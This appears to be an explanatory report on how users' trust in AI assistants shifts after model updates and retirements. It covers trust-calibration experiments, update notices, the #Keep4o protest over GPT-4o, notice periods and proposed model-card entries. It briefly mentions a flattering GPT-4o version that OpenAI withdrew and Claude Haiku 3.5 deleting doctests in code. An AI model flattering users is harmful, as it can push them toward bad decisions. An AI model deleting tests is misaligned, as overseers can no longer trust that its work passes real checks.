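Adjusting trust half as far each time more than doubles the delay, because each new result counts for less as experience accumulates. If the user in the example adjusted half as far as the formula requires after every try, she would need about 750 tries to reach 75% instead of 150, and about 150 instead of 30 if a notice had reduced the weight of her past experience. These figures extrapolate from a result over ten rounds to hundreds, but they show how much adjusting a little too slowly could matter.

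*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, shows that "half as far" describes few individual reports. That average combines many reports that did not change with a smaller number that changed by nearly the full amount the formula required. After a result, 67.3% of the reports did not change at all, and 76.4% changed by less than five points. Among those that did change, people moved 0.949 times as far as the formula required.

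Biswas and colleagues warn against reading 0.949 as proof that people learn well once they pay attention, because selecting the reports that changed also selects for larger responses. They also point out that a report can stay the same when the underlying belief changes. A person who answers in multiples of ten will still report 70 when their belief shifts from 70 to 73, and a bored person may not move the slider.

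Rounding probably isn't the full explanation, though. Some participants never changed a report after a result in any of the 30 rounds. Their stated belief was off by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a job, while everyone else's error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. Rounding to the nearest ten shifts a report by at most five points. It is unclear whether these participants learned nothing or just didn't bother to report what they had learned.

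People were more likely to change their report when the result was far from what they expected, and somewhat more likely after a failure than after an equally surprising success. This is mildly good news for someone whose assistant has become worse, provided she notices the failures. If she is 90% sure that a formula will work, each failure is a big surprise, and after the update about three in every ten would fail.

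The two papers suggest that people's stated beliefs change slowly, but they can't show whether this holds after an update. The assistant's accuracy stayed fixed within each job, nobody announced a new version, and participants hadn't spent months getting used to the assistant. The second paper also reanalyzes the first one's data, so the two count as one experiment.

The closest the experiment came to an update was the switch from one job to the next. For every 10 points higher that people rated the assistant at the end of one job, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the jobs were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants had no way to know the jobs were unrelated, and an assistant that plans a good trip may well answer questions better than one that doesn't.

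On this evidence, people who know that something has changed keep perhaps a third of their old belief. An update notice signals a similar change, but users would probably keep more of their old belief, because an assistant with the same name and job looks more like its old self than an assistant doing a new job.

The carry-over could also pull down the office worker's belief in the model on dates, the one task that improved. If her belief in formulas fell by 40 points, the experiment's rates would lower her belief in an unfamiliar task by 12 to 17 points. The effect on dates may be weaker because she already has experience with them, but it would still be downward.

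Outdated beliefs about a model matter because people act on them. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed 30 invented patients with help from a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time, and rated their trust in it after each case. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers didn't assign trust at random, so some of the gap may come from differences between doctors. Still, a user who expects a model to be right 90% of the time after an update has lowered its accuracy to 70% is in the same position as the doctors whose trust was high.

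Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to counter the effect while people were working. The assistant gave reasons against its own advice when trust was high and reasons for it when trust was low. Across doctors and laypeople answering science questions, this cut wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected advice by up to 38%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. The researchers had to ask people how much they trusted the assistant after every case, because none of their methods could infer this accurately from behaviour. After an update, a provider would at least know which tasks the model had become worse at and could show counter-arguments on those tasks for a few weeks, though nobody has tested that.

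### "The model has been updated"

The example assumed that a notice makes people less sure of their old beliefs. One experiment suggests that it also changes the beliefs themselves. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had 300 people judge whether a simulated AI had named a picture correctly. Half saw shapes and half saw animals. Some pictures were easy, such as a rectangle or a horse. Others were too hard for nearly everyone, such as a markhor (a wild goat) or a shape the researchers had invented and named a "scleratice".

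The AI was right in 8 of the first 10 rounds, 2 of the next 10 and 8 of the last 10. Participants never learned the correct answers, but they could see the mistakes on the easy pictures. Before the last 10 rounds, the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better, announced that its model had been updated, or gave no message. Each of these five conditions had 30 participants per task.

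On a seven-point questionnaire, average trust fell during the bad stage from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. The AI then performed identically for everyone. In both tasks, people who had read the update message ended up about 0.7 points more trusting than people who got no message, and more trusting than participants had been at the start. Trust was second highest after the apology, no higher after the promise than after no message, and lowest after the denial.

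The update gave people good reason to discount the ten bad rounds, because a different model had produced them. But discounting those rounds completely would only return trust to its level after the first stage, when the AI was just as accurate as it was after the update. For trust to rise higher, people had to believe that an update makes a model better than it ever was. One participant wrote, "I assumed the updated model would produce more accurate judgements."

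Each of the four texts opened with an acknowledgement that the participant's trust had declined and closed with the hope of regaining it, so the message was not a neutral notice. This one also described technical improvements. A six-second pause made the update look real, and the AI did get much better afterwards. Pareek and colleagues had no group in which the AI got worse after the message, which is the case that matters most for a warning. They compared the messages by questionnaire, so it is unclear whether the extra trust led people to accept more of the AI's answers.

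The effect of such a message on the user with the formulas depends on how much weight she gives her past experience after reading it. Suppose she reads "we've improved the model" and raises her estimate from 90% to 95%. If she also counts her past experience as only 10 tries, her estimate will fall to 75% after 40 formulas, compared with 30 after a neutral notice and 150 with no notice. If she gives her past experience full weight, she will need 200. So even an over-optimistic notice could leave her better calibrated within weeks than no notice would, or it could leave her worse calibrated. Nobody has measured how much weight people give their past experience after reading such a notice, but asking the two hypothetical questions that Biswas and colleagues used would measure it.

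Participants in the experiment also used the AI's answers on familiar pictures to judge its answers on unfamiliar ones. The odds that they accepted its name for an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high if it had just named a familiar one correctly. This works as long as the AI is about equally good at both. When an update improves one kind of answer and worsens another, the answers a user can check become a misleading guide to the rest.

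### When only the explanations change

People may also judge an update by how different the new version looks. To isolate this effect, Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, changed an AI's explanations but gave every group the same answers. In one experiment, 361 people decided whether mushrooms were poisonous, and in two others, 394 and 412 people predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. For each case, the AI gave a prediction and highlighted the two facts that had counted most.

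After 15 cases, the researchers told participants that the model was being updated and made them wait. For the next 15 cases, one group saw the same two kinds of reasons as before, a second usually saw one of them replaced, and a third usually saw both replaced. The AI was right 10 times before the update and 12 times after, but participants got no feedback, so the reasons were the most obvious sign of a change.

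The new reasons had no reliable effect in any experiment on how often people's final answers agreed with the AI. That was appropriate, since the three groups had received identical advice. What people said about the AI changed only for loans, where they had opinions of their own. They said they trusted the AI more when it switched from citing a borrower's home state to citing income and credit score, and less when it switched the other way.

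Across all participants, these shifts in stated trust were small (0.27 and 0.20 standard deviations), and both were just within the range that chance could produce. As with compatibility, the effect was clearer among people who knew the old model well. Those who had correctly learned its patterns shifted by 0.52 standard deviations in each direction.

Wang and Yin also found that the more the same participants thought the explanations had changed, the more accurate they thought the new model was. This held for both the mushroom and loan tasks, even when the new explanations made less sense. The researchers suspect that people take visible change as a sign of progress because companies advertise new versions as better. The finding is a correlation between two opinions, so it's weaker evidence than the comparison between groups. Every group also heard that the model had been updated, so the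 study can't show the effect of the announcement itself.

If the suspicion is right, a change of style could mislead users without the provider intending it. An assistant with a new layout and tone after an update would look more improved than one with the same gains and its old style.

### Old and new side by side

A demonstration shows people the old version's answer next to the new one's, which neither a notice nor their own results can do. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* argues that when a compatible update would sacrifice too much accuracy, users need efficient explanations of how the model has changed. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether demonstrations can provide such explanations and whether the choice of examples matters.

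The AI in the study was a small agent that moved around a board of squares. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, lost 2 for a red ball and 3 for stepping in lava, and lost a tenth of a point with every step. It chose each move by following a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The researchers had trained six policies in advance with different priorities. One might avoid lava no matter what, while another might give more weight to a certain colour of ball.

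The 280 participants first learned the game by playing it. Then, in each of five rounds, they watched the agent play a board and corrected any move they disagreed with. The program looked at policies similar to the current one and proposed the one that agreed best with all the corrections so far. This was the update. It could make the agent worse, and the researchers told participants so. What came next depended on the group:

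| Group | People | What they saw after each update |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 69 | A text saying that the agent had been updated |
| Familiar board | 62 | Both versions playing the board they had just corrected |
| Random board | 76 | Both versions playing one of 18 boards, drawn at random |
| Contrast board | 73 | Both versions playing the board on which their scores differed most |

The three groups that saw a demonstration then chose whether to keep the old agent or adopt the new one. A choice counted as correct if the chosen agent had the higher average score over all 18 boards.

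When the update had made the agent worse, people who saw the contrast board chose correctly 72.7% of the time. People who saw the familiar board chose correctly 42.0% of the time, so they adopted the worse agent more often than not. When the update had made the agent better, the contrast board had only a slight advantage. Across all updates, the contrast board also clearly beat the random board.

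Solomon and colleagues conclude that people tend to assume updates are improvements, and the 42.0% seems to fit that. But the familiar board was also misleading evidence. The program had picked the new policy because it agreed with corrections made largely on boards like that one, so the policy tended to look good there. In the notice-only group, where the program adopted every update, 74% of the updates raised the score on the board the person had corrected, but only 65% raised the average over all 18. Many people in the familiar-board group had probably seen the new agent win and concluded that it was better.

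The familiar board was the best one to show if the only question was which agent did better on the corrected board. For updates that helped, people who saw the familiar board chose correctly by that measure 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the contrast board. Similarly, someone who uses an assistant for one narrow job would learn more from an example of the kind of question she asks than from the most dramatic difference elsewhere.

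Participants' satisfaction did not indicate which demonstration had helped. Ratings averaged 4.98 for the familiar board, 4.90 for the contrast board and 4.61 for the random one, and the differences could easily be chance. Participants rated the familiar board significantly higher than the contrast board (5.06 against 4.55) for showing them how their corrections changed the agent. A provider that chose demonstrations by asking users which they liked could therefore choose the one that let most of the bad updates through.

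At the end, participants could earn a bonus by playing a last round themselves or letting their agent play it. The contrast group let the agent play most often, but its lead over the familiar-board and notice-only groups was too small to rule out chance. Better evidence of calibration is that, within the contrast group, people who let the agent play had better agents than people who didn't. The other groups showed no such difference.

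This study shows that looking at good evidence and choosing beats accepting every update. The contrast group finished with better agents than the notice-only group, with an average score of 9.77 against 8.11, and made more correct choices. But the program switched the notice-only group to the new agent every time, and the researchers scored each switch as if the person had chosen it. The study therefore doesn't show whether people who read a notice and could refuse the update would have done any worse.

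The analysis also makes the evidence for the demonstrations look a little stronger than it is. For the main comparisons, the researchers evidently counted every choice separately, even though one person could make five. A stricter test would probably still support a gap of 31 points, but might not support the smaller gaps.

Two other differences from a chatbot matter more. Participants had caused the updates themselves, so they had a personal reason to hope their corrections had worked. They could also refuse a bad update, whereas most chatbot users can't and instead have to decide which of the new version's answers to check.

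### Do contrasting examples exaggerate?

The method that worked best in the experiment shows people the least typical example available. This helps because a few random questions can miss every broken answer, especially after an update such as A, which broke only 20 answers in 1,000. An example picked for contrast can show a broken answer immediately.

For the same reason, a hand-picked failure can't show how common broken answers are. The same failed formula could come from update A or from update B, which broke six times as many answers. A user who sees it learns where the new version can fail, but almost nothing about how often. If she counts it as one of her own results, she will misjudge how reliable the new version is. For example, the user who treats her past experience as 10 tries and expects formulas to work 90% of the time would lower her estimate to 60% after seeing five hand-picked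 failures, when the true figure is 70%. She would lower it just as far if the update had barely affected formulas.

No experiment here shows whether people overreact in this way. Solomon and colleagues asked only which agent was better, so someone who thought a small decline was a disaster would still have chosen correctly. Their contrast group rated the trained agent's skill higher than the familiar-board group did (3.64 against 3.13 on a seven-point scale), but that group had also had a better chance to reject bad updates. Wang and Yin's result is more worrying, because if people read a large visible difference as a large improvement, a striking pair of answers could raise their trust when it should only change where they place that trust.

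Whoever picks the pair also decides whether it favors the old model or the new one. Solomon and colleagues always picked the pair with the largest difference in score, a rule they could apply because every board had a score. A company writing an announcement has an incentive to pick a pair that makes its new model look good. OpenAI's two answers to the cyclist, for example, showed a change the company considered an improvement.

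A fixed rule for choosing examples also has trouble with updates that improve some answers and worsen others. For the office worker, the example with the most contrast might be a formula the update broke or a date it corrected, and either would mislead her about the other half of her work. She would need at least one pair of old and new answers from each subject.

Unlike the agent on the board, a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Suppose that a provider runs a model twice on 1,000 formulas, and that the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right on each run. In about 180 cases, one run will be right and the other wrong (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 1,000), even though the model hasn't changed. A provider would therefore have to repeat each question many times, as Xu and Wu did, before presenting a pair of answers as evidence of a change.

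The obvious fix is to print the failure rate next to the example. Users would read that this formula now fails, along with 30 in every 100 like it, up from 10. The example would show a user what kind of mistake to look for, and she could use the rate to judge how far to lower her estimate without waiting for 30 or 150 results of her own. None of these experiments tested whether people would use the rate or remember only the broken formula.

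## When the change is in the personality

A user can know exactly how an update has changed her assistant and still object to the change. Her trust may be well calibrated, since she can dislike the new version's tone and still judge correctly how often its answers are right. A clearer notice would not help her, because she has no false belief to correct.

OpenAI faced this objection in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

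The protesters had at least three different complaints: they didn't know the change was coming, they could no longer do their work, or they had lost something they were attached to. An earlier announcement would have resolved the first complaint. People who could no longer do their work also needed time and a usable replacement. For people attached to GPT-4o, an earlier announcement would only have told them about the loss sooner.

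### What people said they had lost

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected English posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. After removing duplicates, she had 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post, developed ten categories from the posts, and applied them to the whole set with high agreement.

The categories formed two main themes. Lai calls one instrumental dependency, meaning people had built their work around the model. The other is relational attachment, meaning they treated it as a friend or companion.

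| Theme in the post | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment only | 309 | 20.9% |
| Dependency only | 99 | 6.7% |
| Both | 93 | 6.3% |
| Neither | 981 | 66.2% |

Attachment appeared in 402 posts (27%) and dependency in 192 (13%). Almost half of the posts about work also expressed attachment, so a provider can't neatly separate users who rely on the model for work from users who are attached to it. Most posts fitted none of the ten categories.

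One creative professional described GPT-4o as a business partner and called losing it without warning a huge blow. Notice would have helped this person prepare. Another user, who had called the assistant Hugh, wrote "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye", which notice would have provided. But no announcement could have fixed the loss described by a third user, who had named the assistant Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

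Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned private disappointment into a demand for rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, consent or having a say, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Expressions of grief showed no such difference.

The evidence for this is thin. Most of the effect comes from 31 posts that used strong words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which also made claims about rights. Of the 41 posts that described the loss of choice explicitly but less strongly, 14.6% made such claims, the same rate as in posts that hardly mentioned it. A few prolific accounts could have written many of the 31 posts, and people who already think in terms of rights are also more likely to write "forced".

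The hashtag selected for people who wanted GPT-4o back. The sample leaves out people who preferred GPT-5, didn't notice the switch, grieved in private, or posted in other languages or elsewhere. Lai adds that people write public posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger.

Users of companion apps also compare new versions with old ones. In *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, Munira and Manikonda (2026) studied Character AI, an app for chatting with AI characters. They matched 210,840 Google Play reviews from May 2023 to September 2025 to the app version that was current when each was posted. Common phrases in the 53,927 reviews with one or two stars included "bring back old C.AI", "used to love app" and "worse every update".

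Reviewers complained about content filters, failed logins, advertisements and technical faults, as well as personality and poorer conversations. Words for anger and sadness were only slightly more common in negative reviews of versions whose average rating had changed sharply.

Munira and Manikonda call a version a "shock" if its average rating differs from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars. But 0.3 is roughly the average change from one version to the next, so a shock may not be unusual. Chance could produce many of them. If individual ratings typically vary by 1.5 stars around the average, the average ratings of two equally good versions with 50 reviews each will differ by more than 0.3 stars about a third of the time. The paper doesn't describe a minimum number of reviews per version.

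The sample leaves out iPhone users and everyone who never wrote a review, including people who simply stopped using the app. The language analysis also leaves out those who liked the changes. Because the researchers did not follow individuals, a lower rating may mean that different people wrote reviews, not that anyone changed their mind. The study could also miss updates to the model, since a company can change it on its servers without releasing a new version of the app.

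### Backlash and recovery on Reddit

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, provide a wider view. They gathered 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities between October 2022 and December 2025. An AI model labelled posts as positive, neutral or negative towards the chatbot they mentioned, and its labels matched people's fairly well in a check of 150 posts. The researchers then compared equal periods before and after 35 model releases. These are five of them, with the changes in percentage points:

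| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | +3.1 | −4.3 |
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 |

GPT-5 had the worst reception of any OpenAI release in the study. Posts about OpenAI's models had already been getting more negative by about 0.12 points a week, but ten weeks of that trend would account for only 1.2 points of the 10.3-point shift.

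Complaints that grew after GPT-5's release match Lai's two themes. Some people described losing a familiar companion. Others said the change had broken their writing and coding routines, or thought performance had fallen.

The changes in the table are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o's own launch in May 2024 had a mixed reception, and people complained that features from OpenAI's demonstration were not yet available. Fifteen months later, some users called the same model irreplaceable. Perhaps users grew more attached to it with use, although the complaints and the praise may have come from different people.

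After GPT-5.1 arrived in November 2025, complaints about removed features fell sharply. Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe this as a partial recovery, with less anger but no great enthusiasm. GPT-5.1's warmer tone may have caused the recovery, but OpenAI had also restored GPT-4o for paying users in August, and people had had three months to get used to GPT-5 or leave. A comparison of posts before and after one date can't separate these explanations.

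Users can also be hostile after a release for reasons that have little to do with the model's personality. After Claude 4.1 was released, many users posted complaints about declining quality, and Anthropic acknowledged a fault that affected Opus 4.1 from 28 to 31 August 2025. Those users needed the fault fixed and honestly explained rather than the old model's personality restored.

The researchers recommend keeping established models available during transitions where possible. They also advise companies to advertise only what people can use at launch, prepare for extra demand, show concrete uses and keep monitoring reactions afterwards. The suggestions are sensible, but the researchers did not test them. The releases differed in many ways, and no comparable group of users kept the old model while others lost it.

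Reddit users are probably more technical and quicker to adopt new tools than most ChatGPT users, and the sample leaves out people who never post. The main analysis may also leave out some of the most relevant posts. The researchers write that they kept only posts mentioning a single model, which would exclude posts comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 by name, though their appendix describes a looser rule.

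### Fifteen, thirty and ninety days

After the August protest, Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever decided to retire GPT-4o, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). Its notice periods since then have varied widely:

| Model | Announced | Left or leaves ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | About three months |
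| GPT-4o | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.6 | By 24 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 | About a month |

Of these models, GPT-4o had the most publicly devoted users and got the shortest notice. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on the same day, but Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that OpenAI had announced that removal in November. OpenAI gave limited usage as the reason for retiring both o3 and GPT-4.5, but its release notes do not explain why o3 got three times as much notice.

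Organisations had more time than individuals. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions) until 3 April 2026. That gave them 64 days from the announcement. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas off the model, and because they preferred its conversational style and warmth. OpenAI now considered its newer models good enough in these respects. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models let it focus on the ones most people use.

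The 0.1% figure would mean that 100,000 of every 100 million daily ChatGPT users actively chose GPT-4o. Only paying subscribers could make that choice, so if OpenAI divided by all users, the figure understates the model's popularity among people who had the option. Many people also stay with the default model. The figure does show that few users would lose GPT-4o, but it doesn't measure how much the loss would matter to them.

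Other companies also retire models in stages. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*, Anthropic labels a model active at first, legacy when updates stop, and deprecated when it has a retirement date. A deprecated model still works, but requests to it fail once it is retired. A label like "deprecated" helps only people who see it and know that it means they should prepare to switch.

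More notice has not prevented protests. The #Keep4o hashtag was active again around GPT-4o's retirement in February, and people also raised concerns about accessibility, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*. In November 2026 OpenAI gave about a month's notice of GPT-5.6's retirement and made GPT-6.2 Sol the default. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) reported protests from users losing their favourite model, and Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported that fans considered GPT-6.2 inferior. It is unknown whether the warning made their reaction milder.

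OpenAI gave more practical help in September 2026, when it announced plans to retire custom GPTs. It advised people to review the ones they relied on, find out who else needed access and test the replacements when they became available. OpenAI could not yet give a single retirement date, but this checklist is more useful to someone whose work is at risk than an acknowledgement that the loss will be frustrating.

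### The old tone on a new model

Companies can also offer an old model's manner in a new model. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* reported that with GPT-5.1, OpenAI added Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky to its existing styles. By January 2026, users could also adjust warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI said feedback from GPT-4o users had helped shape these controls and its newer models' personality.

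Tone settings suit people who miss short, cheerful answers. They are less likely to satisfy Rui's owner, who identified the companion with one particular model. Companies can also change or remove these settings, as OpenAI did when it ended the "Nerdy" style in March 2026. Ibrahim and colleagues found that asking a model to be warm can lower its accuracy, so a user who restores a warm tone may also get less accurate answers.

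When OpenAI retires a model, old conversations continue on a newer one. Someone who reopens a chat from last year will find every message in place, but the next reply may sound quite different. Keeping the history helps with work, since the files and decisions are still there, but it can make the difference more obvious to a user who was attached to the old model.

Even users who selected the old model did not always get it. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that if a user had chosen a model that doesn't reason before answering, ChatGPT would send sensitive parts of the conversation, such as signs of acute distress, to GPT-5 Instant. GPT-4o was one such model, so a person who valued it for comfort could get a different model just when she was most upset. ChatGPT would tell her which model was active if she asked, but she would first have to suspect a switch.

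OpenAI had a serious reason for switching models in the middle of a conversation. It had worked with mental health experts to make GPT-5 Instant better at recognising distress and directing people to help. But if the switch is unannounced, users can again complain that they did not know about the change, including those who believe they have kept their old version.

### Should a company keep a model people love?

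The case for continuity rests partly on the company's conduct. Lai argues that a company that deliberately gives its product a companion-like personality takes on duties about how the relationship ends. When GPT-5.1 came out, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, wrote that the company wanted ChatGPT "to feel like yours". A user who takes that seriously can reasonably object when the company treats the model as interchangeable.

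People who use a model for work have a similar claim. They spend months learning how to phrase requests and when to check the results, and the company benefits because they keep paying. Retiring the model makes much of that effort worthless. If the new version needs different instructions, the company can't fairly dismiss their complaint as a preference for the familiar.

Moving to a competitor is little help to a user attached to a model, because she can't take the model with her. In the #Keep4o posts, Lai found few accounts of people moving elsewhere. The right to end a contract under the EU's 2019 directive is also of little use to her, since by leaving she would lose what she wants to keep.

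However, keeping every model is expensive. Each one needs computers, maintenance and safety work, which takes staff time away from newer models. OpenAI hasn't published what keeping GPT-4o would have cost, so outsiders can't judge how large the expense was. A model with few users needs less computing power, which weakens this argument somewhat, but some of the work is the same no matter how many people use it.

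The more serious objection is that the warmth people loved may have harmed some of them. OpenAI had to withdraw an especially flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. An assistant that always takes the user's side can feel supportive while encouraging a bad decision. Not all users of companion products want stronger attachments, and some Character AI reviewers warned others about addiction and advised them to stop using the app.

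This does not prove that OpenAI should have removed GPT-4o. The people who protested in August were not defending the April version, which OpenAI had already replaced. Some said the model had relieved their anxiety or depression. Neither Lai nor Rahimzadeh and colleagues measured users' health, so their studies can't show whether these people were better off with GPT-4o. The strength of the protest doesn't show this either, because people can be deeply attached to something whether it helps or harms them.

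In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec discouraging language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. But the next month it offered users more ways to make ChatGPT friendly, while Simo said the company had to be vigilant about attachment.

The reason for retiring a model should determine what the company offers in its place. If the problem is cost, the company could keep the old model for a limited time or charge more for it. If the problem is harm, the company should not sell continued access to the most attached users, who need to know about the risk. In January 2026, OpenAI cited low usage and improved replacements as its reasons for retiring GPT-4o, not harm. Those reasons don't seem to justify giving GPT-4o's users 15 days' notice when o3's users later got 90.

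### What notice, time and choice can each do

Advance notice addresses the complaint "I did not know" if people see it and it includes the date and the replacement. It also gives them time to save conversations, finish a project or say goodbye. But it doesn't improve the replacement, and some people may just become upset about the loss sooner.

A transition period, during which both versions are available, helps people whose work depends on the old one. It has to be long enough for that work to come up. If the office worker with her ten formulas a month also writes a month-end report, the length of the overlap determines how much she can test:

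| Overlap | Formulas she can try | Month-end reports she can try |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 5 | 0 or 1 |
| 30 days | 10 | 1 |
| 90 days | 30 | 3 |

If the old version stays available for only 15 days, a user who writes reports with it might not write a single one before it disappears. In 90 days, she can try a report on the new version, change her instructions and try again while she can still go back to the old one. A novelist halfway through a book could need longer. For a user attached to the old version, the overlap postpones the loss and lets her find out whether the new one is as cold as she fears.

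Of the three, only a lasting choice of version preserves what an attached user wants, and only if the version stays fixed. Keeping the name is not enough, since OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o under the same name. Organisations have more choice than individuals, but even they may struggle to find out which models they can choose. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says administrators can turn on older models for a limited period. It first lists GPT-4o as retired and no longer available, then includes it among the models they can turn on.

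Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. An archive preserves what the model wrote but can't reply. Continued access lets users keep talking to the old model and avoid unwanted changes of tone, but they miss later fixes, including better responses when they are in distress.

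## Writing and testing a notice

OpenAI's release note of 10 February 2026 for GPT-5.2 Instant is typical of current release notes in that it describes a change of style without giving figures. OpenAI told users to expect replies "more measured and grounded in tone" and clearer answers to advice and how-to questions, with the most important information first. Someone who follows the assistant's instructions for home repairs could not tell from the note whether those instructions were still correct.

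OpenAI could instead have published a detailed entry in the model card for people who want to look up a change, and a short notice in ChatGPT for people whose habits no longer fit the model. It published no test results for this update, so every result in the drafts below is invented, including which tasks got better or worse. Nothing suggests that the real update made the model less reliable at anything.

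Some features of the two designs have better evidence than others. "Direct" means the evidence comes from experiments on AI models or their users. "Analogy" means it comes from something else, such as drug warnings. "Judgement" means the feature seems sensible but nobody has tested it.

### The model card entry

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* proposed "update cards" in 2025. After each update, the developer would publish new performance figures and describe changes in the model's limits and biases, or highlight the changed parts of the existing model card. The paper also cautions that a developer that updates a model every other day could not keep the cards current, and that a general description may not help someone deciding a particular case.

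The second doubt is a good reason to report results for named groups of tasks:

| Feature of the card entry | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks gained and lost, counted separately | Direct | Recent GPT updates brought both, and averages hid this |
| Compatibility for each task group | Direct | One update kept far more of the old right answers in school mathematics than in professional knowledge |
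| Changes in refusals and tone, as rates | Direct | Researchers have measured changes in style between versions |
| What the provider did not test | Analogy | Some people trusted AI replies more when a checking tool had not flagged them |
| The exact versions and dates compared | Judgement | Nobody can repeat the comparison without them |

The direct evidence shows that the information exists but can't be seen in an average. No experiment has tested whether people use such a card well.

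For the February update, the provider would compare the new version with the one that ChatGPT had used since the system prompt change of 22 January. It would ask both versions the same 1,000 questions in each group several times, and count a question as right if most of the answers were right:

| Task group (all figures invented) | Right before | Right after | Lost | Gained | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
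| Facts about work, rent and tax | 780 | 850 | 20 | 90 | 97.4% |
| Step-by-step instructions | 900 | 850 | 80 | 30 | 91.1% |
| Spreadsheet formulas | 880 | 880 | 10 | 10 | 98.9% |

Overall accuracy rises from 85.3% to 86.0% (both invented), so a card with only the average would show a small improvement. The entry should also show how much results vary by chance between runs of the same version. If two runs of the old version differed by nine formulas lost and nine gained (invented), readers could see that the ten in the table are about what chance would produce.

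A second table would replace OpenAI's adjectives with things a tester can count:

| Behaviour (all figures invented) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an exclamation mark | 24% | 9% |
| Answers with the main point in the first two sentences | 62% | 84% |
| Advice to delay or drop a risky plan | 31% | 30% |
| Refusals of ordinary requests | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The woman who plans to open a bakery could have read "measured and grounded" in three ways. She would learn from these tables that the wording had become calmer, the advice was about as cautious as before, and its factual claims were more often correct.

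The entry would end with two plain sentences. One would describe the most common new mistake, leaving out a preparatory step, which the model did in 52 of the 80 lost instructions (invented). The other would list what the provider had not tested, such as voice conversations, languages other than English and chats of more than 30 messages (also invented).

Real losses can be just as easy to describe. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports how successive Claude models treated doctests, which are small examples in a program's documentation that also serve as tests. Claude Haiku 3 kept all the doctests when it worked on Python code, Haiku 3.5 deleted all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all. A card for Haiku 3.5 could list this as "deletes doctests", and a programmer would know what to look for.

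### Finding changes that nobody predicted

The provider can fill in these tables only for tasks and behaviours it thought to test. Researchers have begun to automate the search for other differences, which they call model diffing. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a method that works as follows:

1. Both versions answer the same 1,000 requests, taken from a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
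2. Another language model compares each pair of answers and notes the differences.
3. A program groups similar notes, and a language model summarises each group as a claim, such as "the new version uses more tables".
4. A language model acting as judge checks each claim against answers to 500 other requests.

The last step produces two numbers, frequency and accuracy. Frequency is the share of answer pairs in which the judge finds the behaviour at all. Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the behaviour appears more in the version the claim names.

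Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview and found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. They confirmed both by counting. They also used a second method, which looks for differences in the internal activity of a model that reads the answers. It described the extra tables as more "pipe" and "hyphen" characters, which is correct, but a notice that mentioned tables would be far more useful.

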